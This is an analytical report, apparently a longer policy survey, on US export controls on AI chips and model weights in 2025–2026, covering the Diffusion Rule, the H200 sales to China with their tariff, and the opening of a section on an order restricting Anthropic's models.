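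The Dutch government objects mainly to who would decide. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and said that Europeans must determine their own economic future, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His trade minister left for Washington the day after the text came out. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that allies should settle export restrictions by consultation, as IO+ reports. Even some supporters of tighter controls are wary of coercion. FDD, a Washington research institute, wants higher barriers, but its *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) recommends using unilateral controls only as a last resort. Allied governments license these machines, inspect the companies and hold much of the information about who buys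 what, so a resentful ally could weaken the controls even while obeying them.

China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the act could threaten 5 to 7 billion euros of the company's sales, which totaled 32.7 billion euros in 2025. But Morningstar also thought ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand is so strong. The lost revenue is therefore a weaker objection to the act during an AI boom than it would be in a slump.

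ASML also objects that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to use an inferior local machine, and a local toolmaker without customers has trouble improving. But China made chip self-sufficiency a national goal in 2014, long before these controls, and is pursuing it regardless of what ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine but still had great difficulty matching Western optics.

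Both sides may be right over different periods. Cutting off tools, parts and servicing would hurt Chinese factories at once, while local toolmakers, even with the extra push, would take years to produce machines that work in volume. The case for the MATCH Act is therefore strongest for someone who thinks the next few years of AI will matter most, and weaker for someone who expects a long competition, in which the West would want Chinese factories to keep depending on its machines. The bill's 240-day timetable would also weaken its immediate effect by giving Chinese companies time to stockpile. Under the June text, Commerce could extend the deadline only if it reported what it had done to prevent stockpiling.

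## The first control on model weights and its withdrawal, 2025 to 2026

At the end of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled AI chip exports mainly to China and a few dozen other countries. A company in Poland or India could buy any number of Nvidia chips, and no entry on the control list covered model weights. A week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export the most advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply.

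### Three groups of countries

The chip requirement covered all chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, and computers containing them. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination, so the requirement applied to chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. The requirement's practical effect depended on the buyer's country.

The first group was the United States and 18 partners: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Under a new exception, companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in these countries could keep buying chips without a license. They had to promise not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the new control on weights.

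For D:5 countries and Macau, BIS left its existing restrictions in place. Every other country fell into a third group, which included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Buyers there faced limits on the combined total processing performance (TPP) of their chips. Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives a rough number of chips:

| Route for buyers in the third group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
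|---|---|---|
| Exception for small purchases, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small purchases needed only a certificate from the buyer and reports to BIS, not a license. For larger ones, BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap, and then deny further applications. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

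BIS gave the most generous terms to data center operators it had approved in advance as "validated end users." A national approval covered one company in one country. The company's chip limit was set to rise eightfold by 2027, and its chips did not count toward the country's cap. A universal approval, open only to companies from the first group of countries, let an operator build in most of the world under a single authorization. The operator had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in first-group countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American operators also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have installed the equivalent of up to 70,000 in India.

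Approved operators had to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards and have no ties, including joint research, to specified foreign military or military-intelligence organizations. They also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and report their inventory twice a year. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they could verify that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times," the delay before a machine answers a message from a secure server nearby. An operator can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that answers within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometers from the server.

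### Which models the rule controlled

The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose training computation as a proxy for ability because researchers had found that models of a given design generally perform better when trained with more computation. Models below the threshold were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve little. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the threshold was ten times the computation used to train models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

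The regulation explains how to count the operations. When a simple network processes one piece of training data, it multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total. With N weights, this takes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so the total is 6N for each piece. For a language model trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), this gives the standard estimate

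training operations = 6 × N × D.

A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26,

just over the threshold. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. In that case N is roughly the number in use, and the same trillion-weight model could train on far more text before reaching the limit.

Operations for later training, such as fine-tuning, also counted, but those for collecting and selecting the data did not. BIS added a provision for models trained on the output of other models. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. For example, a developer might train a small model with 5 × 10^25 operations,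 a fifth of them on text generated by its own closed model, which took 8 × 10^25 to train. The small model's total would be at least 1.3 × 10^26, so its weights would need a license. Without this provision, developers could have transferred much of a large model's ability to a smaller model that the control did not cover.

The caps on chips would still have allowed some countries to train a model above the threshold for weights, 10^26 operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic rate for training, would take about 8,000 years to perform that many. About 32,000 H100s could do it in three months. A buyer limited to one year's small-purchase allowance would need almost five years, but a country that put its entire cap for ordinary licenses into one cluster could reach the threshold in about two months. The caps would have kept such countries behind the leaders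 only if the leaders kept building much larger models, as BIS expected. BIS had set the limits for national operators at roughly 12 months behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

### Who could receive controlled weights

The rule set a presumption of denial for license applications involving recipients based outside the first group. Companies from first-group countries could use the license exception, including at facilities in any other country except Macau and the D:5 countries. Facilities outside the first group had to meet security guidelines. BIS also exempted the regular, permanent employees of first-group companies from the deemed-export requirement, so an American developer could still let an Indian engineer on its staff work with the weights.

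A model trained abroad could also be subject to the EAR. BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule that treated a data center as a "plant" and its chips as major components of that plant. If the chips were advanced ones subject to the EAR, any weights the data center produced were too, provided they were above the threshold. For example, if an Emirati company trained such a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, the chips would be under US jurisdiction because they were made with American chipmaking technology, and the weights would be because they were produced on those chips. The company would have needed a US license to send its own model to a Saudi customer, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial. The license requirement would have remained even if the company later fine-tuned the model on uncontrolled chips.

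If an American cloud provider trained a covered model for the US subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, it could hand over the weights without exporting anything. The subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent. BIS listed this as a red flag and warned that a provider could be liable for aiding a violation.

BIS put no new restrictions on using advanced models over the internet. It regarded remote access as a way to share the models' benefits while keeping the weights in secure places. In June 2026 the government took a very different view of remote access to two models that Anthropic hosted.

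### Why published weights stayed outside the rule

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software is "published" once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for instance by posting it on a website open to anyone. With narrow exceptions, published material is not subject to the EAR, so the note to 4E091 that excluded published weights mostly restated existing law.

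Because of the exclusion for published weights, a developer would have needed a license to send controlled weights to one customer in India but not to post the same file online for the whole world. Many developers attach conditions to weights they call open. If a developer approved each recipient or forbade recipients to share the file, the weights might not have counted as published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also defended the exclusion on policy grounds. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. Open weights let small research groups study safety, and let small companies build products such as translation tools. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now." Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the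 more practical reason that nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of weights once they are public.

Two further provisions extended the exclusion to some closed models. The first exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the strongest open model on a range of widely used benchmarks. If matching that open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough open model. BIS accepted this because nobody has much reason to steal weights weaker than those they can download.

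The second provision covered closed models built on open ones. A developer could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of private training to published weights, or a quarter of the figure for matching the strongest open model, whichever was higher. In the same example, the allowance would be a quarter of 2 × 10^26, or 5 × 10^25. (The rule's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25.)

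*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the result for covering only a narrow class of models and leaving out most open-source development. This is accurate, although BIS intended the control to be narrow. A more serious problem is that Chinese companies also publish strong models. According to Just Security, a site on law and security policy, these models are spreading in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains. An American ban on publishing weights would not remove them, and would probably send some users of American open models to Chinese ones. Another Just Security article argues that controls on open models would force developers to check each user's identity, which would end open access without effectively reducing foreign risks and would do little about misuse at home. A ban on publication would also face First Amendment objections.

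### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But he argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

Useful controls must then apply before publication, or to something other than the weights. Chips are the clearest case, because a developer needs them to train an advanced model whether or not it later publishes the weights. Limits on renting chips also apply at the training stage. They could prevent or delay the next model, but would not help against one that is already public.

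Unpublished weights are another possible point of control, since a license requirement can still stop a developer from giving them to a dangerous recipient. The requirement cannot keep the developer from publishing the weights, and once published they are no longer subject to the EAR.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who wants to serve a large model to millions of people or retrain it extensively still needs substantial computing power. But a small group that wants help with one attack may need only a few machines, so export controls are a poor defense against such a group. Khawam's distinction therefore supports controls aimed at rival states and large companies, which need computing power in bulk.

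### Was the Diffusion Rule a good idea?

The best argument for controlling weights is that a leak is permanent. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that a thief could also more easily remove the developer's safeguards. A license requirement does not directly stop theft, but it can keep weights out of poorly secured facilities. The rule also used the prospect of easier access to get foreign data centers to improve their security.

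This protection was incomplete even as written. The storage conditions applied to weights abroad, while the most advanced American models were mostly on servers in the United States. Export rules are poorly suited to making American companies secure their own computers. The rule would have done more to prevent new security weaknesses abroad than to fix existing ones at home.

For chips, the argument was about diversion to China, including through purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A worldwide requirement would have shown officials where large numbers of chips were going. CSIS describes the rule as an admission that the government could not police every buyer. The rule would have reduced the surplus of chips around the world, leaving fewer that could eventually reach China, and steered most of the rest into a few channels that officials could audit.

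The rule restricted many countries that had given the United States little cause for complaint. Only ten of the 27 members of the European Union were in the first group. Poland, a NATO ally, was left out, although goods move freely between it and Germany, which was included. Defenders could answer that most Polish companies would never want more than 1,700 H100s a year, and that larger buyers could seek approval or rent from an American company's data center. That answer works better for an ordinary business than for a government that wants its own AI industry. As CSIS notes, the aim was to keep middle-group countries at least a generation behind the frontier, even if their companies cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict standards. This gave friendly governments a reason to look for chips elsewhere, although in early 2025 they would have struggled to find enough chips of equal quality.

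BIS expected the rule to add 800 submissions a year, half its 2022 estimate for the first chip controls on China. That number seems low for a worldwide requirement, even allowing for the exceptions. The estimate also leaves out the cost of redesigning data centers and supply chains to qualify.

The threshold of 10^26 operations would also have become outdated. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold. The rule could adjust for stronger open models, but only by exempting more closed ones. Nothing in it lowered the threshold as training became more efficient, though BIS promised to consider better measures of ability. A fixed number was still easier to apply than a test of how dangerous a model was, since a developer sets its computing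 budget before training and so can tell then whether it will need a license. This was a reasonable choice for a first control, provided that officials revised the number often.

The case for the chip caps was weaker than the case for controlling weights. The caps restricted whole countries to catch a few dishonest buyers, and BIS could have begun with the places where it saw the most diversion. It did so in November 2026, when it chose five countries for a license requirement for that reason. The control on weights applied to very few companies, did not restrict remote access, and addressed a harm that nobody could undo.

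### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

The Trump administration never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The notice did not appear for 18 months, and the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

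In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which the President may veto. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or the GAO.

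According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO's ruling of May 12, 2026 accepted that the announced plan to rescind the Diffusion Rule was not yet a final action for Congress to review. But the GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it applied to every exporter and governed future conduct. The instruction did not count as internal procedure, since it suspended licensing and reporting duties for private companies. The GAO took Commerce's own prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace" as confirmation.

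The GAO's decision concerned BIS's promise not to enforce an entire regulation against anyone, which is broader than the usual discretion an agency has not to pursue a particular case. The decision did not make BIS enforce the rule, but it left exporters in an awkward position. Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and advised companies to keep checking their sales against it.

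Suppose an American company had shipped 2,000 H100s to a new Polish customer in July 2025 without a license. The shipment exceeded the limit for small purchases, so it violated the regulations as written. The government had five years to bring a case, so a later administration could have decided to enforce the rule. General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in items with knowledge of a violation, could also have exposed a firm that later serviced the machines to liability. The exporter could have argued that it relied on the government's announcement, which would have been a strong defense in practice but less certain than a published rule.

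BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that restricted renting chips abroad. The rescission ended the worldwide license requirement for chips and the caps that depended on it. Rescission does not by itself excuse earlier violations, but BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced," and after that statement a penalty for ignoring it is very unlikely.

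The rescission also removed 4E091, and BIS did not replace it. As of December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for the weights of advanced AI models, and no amount of training computation triggers a license requirement. Unpublished weights would ordinarily be EAR99 unless another entry describes them, though end-user and end-use controls, including is-informed letters, can still apply.

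## Chip sales to China in return for payment, 2025 to 2026

In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration was tightening chip controls on China while preparing to drop the Diffusion Rule's limits on other countries. By the end of the year it had agreed to let Chinese companies buy chips that were almost seven times as fast as those it had blocked in April, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

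### From the H20 to the H200

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 thresholds, which did not limit memory bandwidth. The April requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials said they worried the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

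In mid-July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses after all, and AMD made a similar announcement about its MI308 chip. In August, newspapers reported that each company would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales in return. President Trump confirmed the arrangement and said he had first asked for 20 percent.

The deal produced little money. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025), although its finance chief, Colette Kress, thought sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. Actual sales that quarter were about $50 million, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million, compared with $750 million on $5 billion. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws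 in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip with the computing speed of the H100 and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25 percent, and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The White House said that the chips would pass through the United States for a security review, and that the government would collect the money as a tariff when they arrived. A presidential proclamation on January 14, 2026, and a BIS rule the next day put this into effect.

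### The January 2026 rule

Chinese buyers still need a license under the rule, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip is below two limits:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000;
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes per second, meaning the combined rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Approximate memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
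|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS now limited memory speed as well as TPP, but it set both limits far above the H20's levels. The TPP limit is less than 1 percent above the TPP of AMD's chip, so BIS seems to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. The chips also had to be already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

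The total TPP of a chip that a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total counts shipments of the same chip from its launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Nvidia could not use this route for another chip made only for China, like the H20, because that chip would have no American sales.

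The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay any orders from American customers for its advanced chips. The exports may not use factory capacity that would otherwise be used to make equally or more advanced chips for American users.

Several conditions concern who will use the chips. The buyer may not be a military or military-intelligence user or a company on the Entity List, and may not give such users remote access. The buyer must also screen its own customers. The applicant must describe that screening and the site's physical security to BIS, and list any intended cloud customers located in, or with parent companies from, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

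If the buyer rents out computing power, it and its customers may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models. The condition would be very hard to enforce, because BIS has no easy way to find out which chips in a Chinese data center trained a particular model.

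Finally, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States and confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The lab must not have a financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample instead of every chip. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan, and to chips going to Chinese-owned data centers in other countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can sell them to China under the new policy. Routing the chips through the United States allows the government to tax them.

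### Collecting 25 percent as an import tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that imports threaten national security. Trump had already used it for tariffs on steel, cars and copper. In Proclamation 11,002, he used it to put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced computing chips, including the H200 and the MI325X.

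The proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, public agencies, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centers. The Commerce Secretary may exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing. With so many exemptions, the tariff may apply only to chips passing through the United States on their way abroad.

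If Nvidia imports an H200 with a declared value of $30,000 for a data center in Texas, it pays no tariff. If the chip is for a data center in Shenzhen, Nvidia pays $7,500, has the batch tested and then exports the chip under its license. The tariff is 25 percent of the chip's value at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, so it may not equal 25 percent of the revenue.

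The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (March 2026) examines three possible legal objections to this arrangement but does not predict how a court would rule on any of them.

### Does the tariff "adjust" imports?

The President has a stronger legal basis for a tariff under Section 232 than under IEEPA, which the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 does not authorize tariffs. In 1976 the Court held that the power to adjust imports under Section 232 includes charging license fees on them, and in the 2026 decision it noted that Section 232 authorizes duties.

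The objection is that this tariff seems meant to charge for permission to sell to China, not to change how many chips the United States imports. The Commerce Secretary had found that the country makes too few chips and depends on foreign factories, but taxing chips that pass through only for testing does little to fix that. The Congressional Research Service adds that the administration announced the arrangement four months before the Secretary's report, and suggests that a critic could describe the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs."

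Defenders can reply that the tariff does encourage domestic production, because it might also apply to some chips for American use that no exemption covers, and because a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. Courts have also traditionally deferred to Presidents on tariffs, though the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may have weakened that deference. The defense would be more convincing if the government could identify a chip for American use that incurred the tariff, or a plan to make H200s for China in an American factory.

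### The ban on license fees

ECRA's ban on license fees covers any fee charged "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. The 15 percent revenue share of 2025 was hard to reconcile with this ban, because the companies would have made payments directly to the government after getting their licenses. The tariff's link to licensing is less direct, since BIS does not charge it and the January rule does not mention it.

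Opponents argue that "in connection with" is broad enough to cover a fee charged under another law. The proclamation and the rule came out a day apart, apply to the same chips and carry out the same announced deal. Defenders answer that the license requirement and the tariff can apply separately. A chip made in Arizona and exported to China would need a license but incur no tariff, and some chips imported for American use might incur the tariff without needing a license.

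The government could also argue that the tariff is not a charge for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an application, because Nvidia owes it for importing chips whether or not it has applied for a license. However, an applicant gets case-by-case review only if it promises to have the chips tested in the United States, so for a chip made in Taiwan, the taxable import is effectively a condition of favorable consideration. The fee ban is therefore a serious objection, but no court appears to have interpreted it.

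### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied it strictly, striking down taxes on insurance for export shipments and a tax on bills of lading (the documents that accompany exported cargo) because such taxes burden exporting itself. General taxes are allowed, so an exporter still pays ordinary income tax.

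The government can argue that the tariff is due when chips enter the country, not when they leave. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay, and it would not apply to chips made in the United States and then exported. But most of the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires a test there, so a court could treat them as already "in course of exportation" when the government taxes them.

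The Export Clause permits user fees, which pay for services that the government provides to exporters. The administration does not appear to have defended the tariff as a user fee, and the defense would be weak. A user fee must roughly match the exporter's use of the service, but this tariff rises with the value of the chip. The government also does not do the testing, since the exporter hires a private lab for it.

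Congress could remove two of the three objections by amending Section 232 and ECRA to allow the payments, but the constitutional objection would remain because Congress has no power to authorize a tax on exports.

### Why almost nobody would sue

To challenge the tariff in court, a plaintiff needs standing, which generally means a concrete injury that the court could remedy. The companies that pay the tariff have such an injury but little reason to sue, because if Nvidia won, the government could stop granting licenses and Nvidia would lose the sales. People who want to sue because they oppose the sales on security grounds would struggle to show that the tariff has injured them personally.

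In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in a Delaware state court, claiming that ECRA prohibits the government from requiring payment in return for chip sales to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, they asked only for access to company records. Winning would therefore leave the tariff in place, though the records could help with a later case against Nvidia's directors.

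Nvidia could become less reluctant to contest the duties now that it has stopped the sales. Importers can normally contest duties in the Court of International Trade and seek refunds, and a company with no China licenses to protect has less to lose by doing so. But Nvidia still depends on BIS for licenses to other countries, and might not want a dispute with the agency.

### Licenses granted and chips delivered

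On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used an exception to ECRA's confidentiality rule to publish records of applications by Nvidia and AMD. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

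All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. The four approvals total 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of all chips approved, but approval does not mean the chips were delivered. The list also does not by itself bar exports, and some buyers were added to it only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

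The records raise other doubts about the screening. The companies rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, described both as suspected smuggling fronts, but he did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took a milder view, noting that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. That is some evidence that officials were selective, though some of the other chips may have been in applications that were still pending.

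The volume limit may also have contributed. If all the approved chips were of the types covered by the January rule, Nvidia and AMD needed American sales of at least 1.76 million such chips to stay within the limit. The full 3.4 million would have required American sales of 6.8 million.

Actual deliveries were far smaller. The records list the chips as approved but not shipped as of May 11. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

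By then the main obstacle was Beijing. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running the models. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries, while most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Several large internet companies eventually got about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Two people cited in the same report, from early November, said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS already considered those chips to have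 reached China.

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If that revenue had come from 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the two people may have overestimated the stockpile.

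On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The $2.4 billion in sales was about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so the company could afford to stop. The government's 25 percent of those sales would be $600 million if the chips' import value equaled their sale price.

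### Whether selling makes sense

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's tools, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of it. If Chinese companies have to switch, their money and experience will help Huawei improve, and Huawei may later compete with Nvidia in other countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." Sales also give American firms revenue they can spend on research.

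Opponents reply that the chips would give a military rival more computing power. At a hearing the day before BIS published the January rule, Mast warned that China would probably "overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold to it freely (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). He also argued that a lead in AI tends to grow, because AI helps to improve AI (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms* (2026)). The H200 is an older chip, but no Chinese chip yet matches it for training.

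The case for selling H200s to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to the supply. Each H200 takes a sale from Huawei, as Huang hoped, if Chinese factories can make as many good chips as their customers want, but if the factories are already selling everything they can make, it gives China more computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The evidence from 2026 points to a shortage. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. The case for selling is weak during a shortage and gets stronger only as Chinese production grows.

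Beijing's response is also a problem for supporters of the sales. It planned to allow H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and to favor Chinese chips for inference, which would reserve a large market for its own chipmakers. That would give China the computing power without much dependence on American chips. Opponents can take little comfort from the small number of deliveries either, because Washington had approved the chips and Beijing was mostly responsible for holding them back.

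A separate objection to the payment is that a 25 percent tariff does not make a dangerous sale safer, and there is no security reason to charge for a harmless one. Earning money from each license also gives the government a reason to approve more of them. Defenders could say that foreign policy involves trade-offs, and that the public should share in the profits from a risk it bears. But the arrangement makes it harder for the United States to ask the Netherlands and Japan to give up their own companies' sales to China on security grounds.

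### Bills to stop or condition the sales

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Nvidia opposed it, saying its foreign sales did not deprive American buyers. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill that December. The January rule's supply conditions have a similar aim but are easier to undo, because BIS can change its own rule without a vote in Congress.

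Mast's bill, H.R. 6875 or the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in December 2025 after Trump's announcement on the H200, would give Congress a say over individual licenses. Accounts of how it would work differ. According to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review licenses and potentially block them. The Congressional Research Service describes a stricter bill, under which BIS generally could not license the covered chips for China unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving the license. If Congress could only block licenses, a sale would go ahead unless Congress acted, and the President could veto a resolution against it. Under the stricter version, a sale would not go ahead if Congress did nothing.

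The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, opposed it. Most Republicans avoided publicly criticizing the President's decision, but several in both chambers were unhappy about the sales, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Congress had not overridden the January rule by late November, when the Commerce Department still cited it as the basis for licensing H200s.

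## The order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the regulations that govern chip sales to China to bar the AI company Anthropic from letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable and Mythos, without a license. The order lasted 18 days. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called it the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

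### From release to withdrawal

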